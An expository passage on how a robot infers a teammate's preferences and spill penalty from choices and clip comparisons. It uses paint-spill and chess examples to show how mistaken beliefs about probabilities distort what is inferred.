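If the robot asks "Should I take the short route?", the teammate's answer depends on both how often they think paint spills and how much they mind. The robot learns the same product, $qw$, that it could have learned by watching. The two clips in the penalty example avoid this problem because both show what happened and both end with a clean floor. If the teammate judges each clip by what it shows plus what they expect to follow, their expectations about the future cancel. Marklund and Van Roy's model of such judgements also works if people ignore the future, since the value of what follows can then be set to zero.

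A preference between clips that end differently needs more careful interpretation. For example, a chess player who prefers clips in which the opponent loses a queen may only want to win. A learner that treated the capture as a goal would try to capture the queen even when doing so loses the game.

The robot can ask about the belief separately: "How often do you think paint spills here?" The answer is useful even if it is wrong about the floor, because the teammate's choices depend on the $q$ they believe. But people may not state such probabilities accurately, and a small error can change the inferred penalty a lot. If the teammate acts on 0.1 but says 0.15, the robot infers a penalty of 20 instead of 30.

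False beliefs can also make a change of environment misleading. Suppose someone levels the floor so that nothing spills, but the teammate still expects a spill on 5% of crossings. They take the short route 38% of the time, instead of the 73% they would if they knew nothing would spill. The robot compares this with the ridged floor and infers a spill penalty of 15 and a dislike of the short route worth 1.5, which fit the teammate's choices on both floors perfectly. A third floor would expose the error. On the waxed floor, the robot would expect about 29 crossings in 1,000 trips and see about 7. It still wouldn't know which floor the teammate was wrong about, so it would have to ask.
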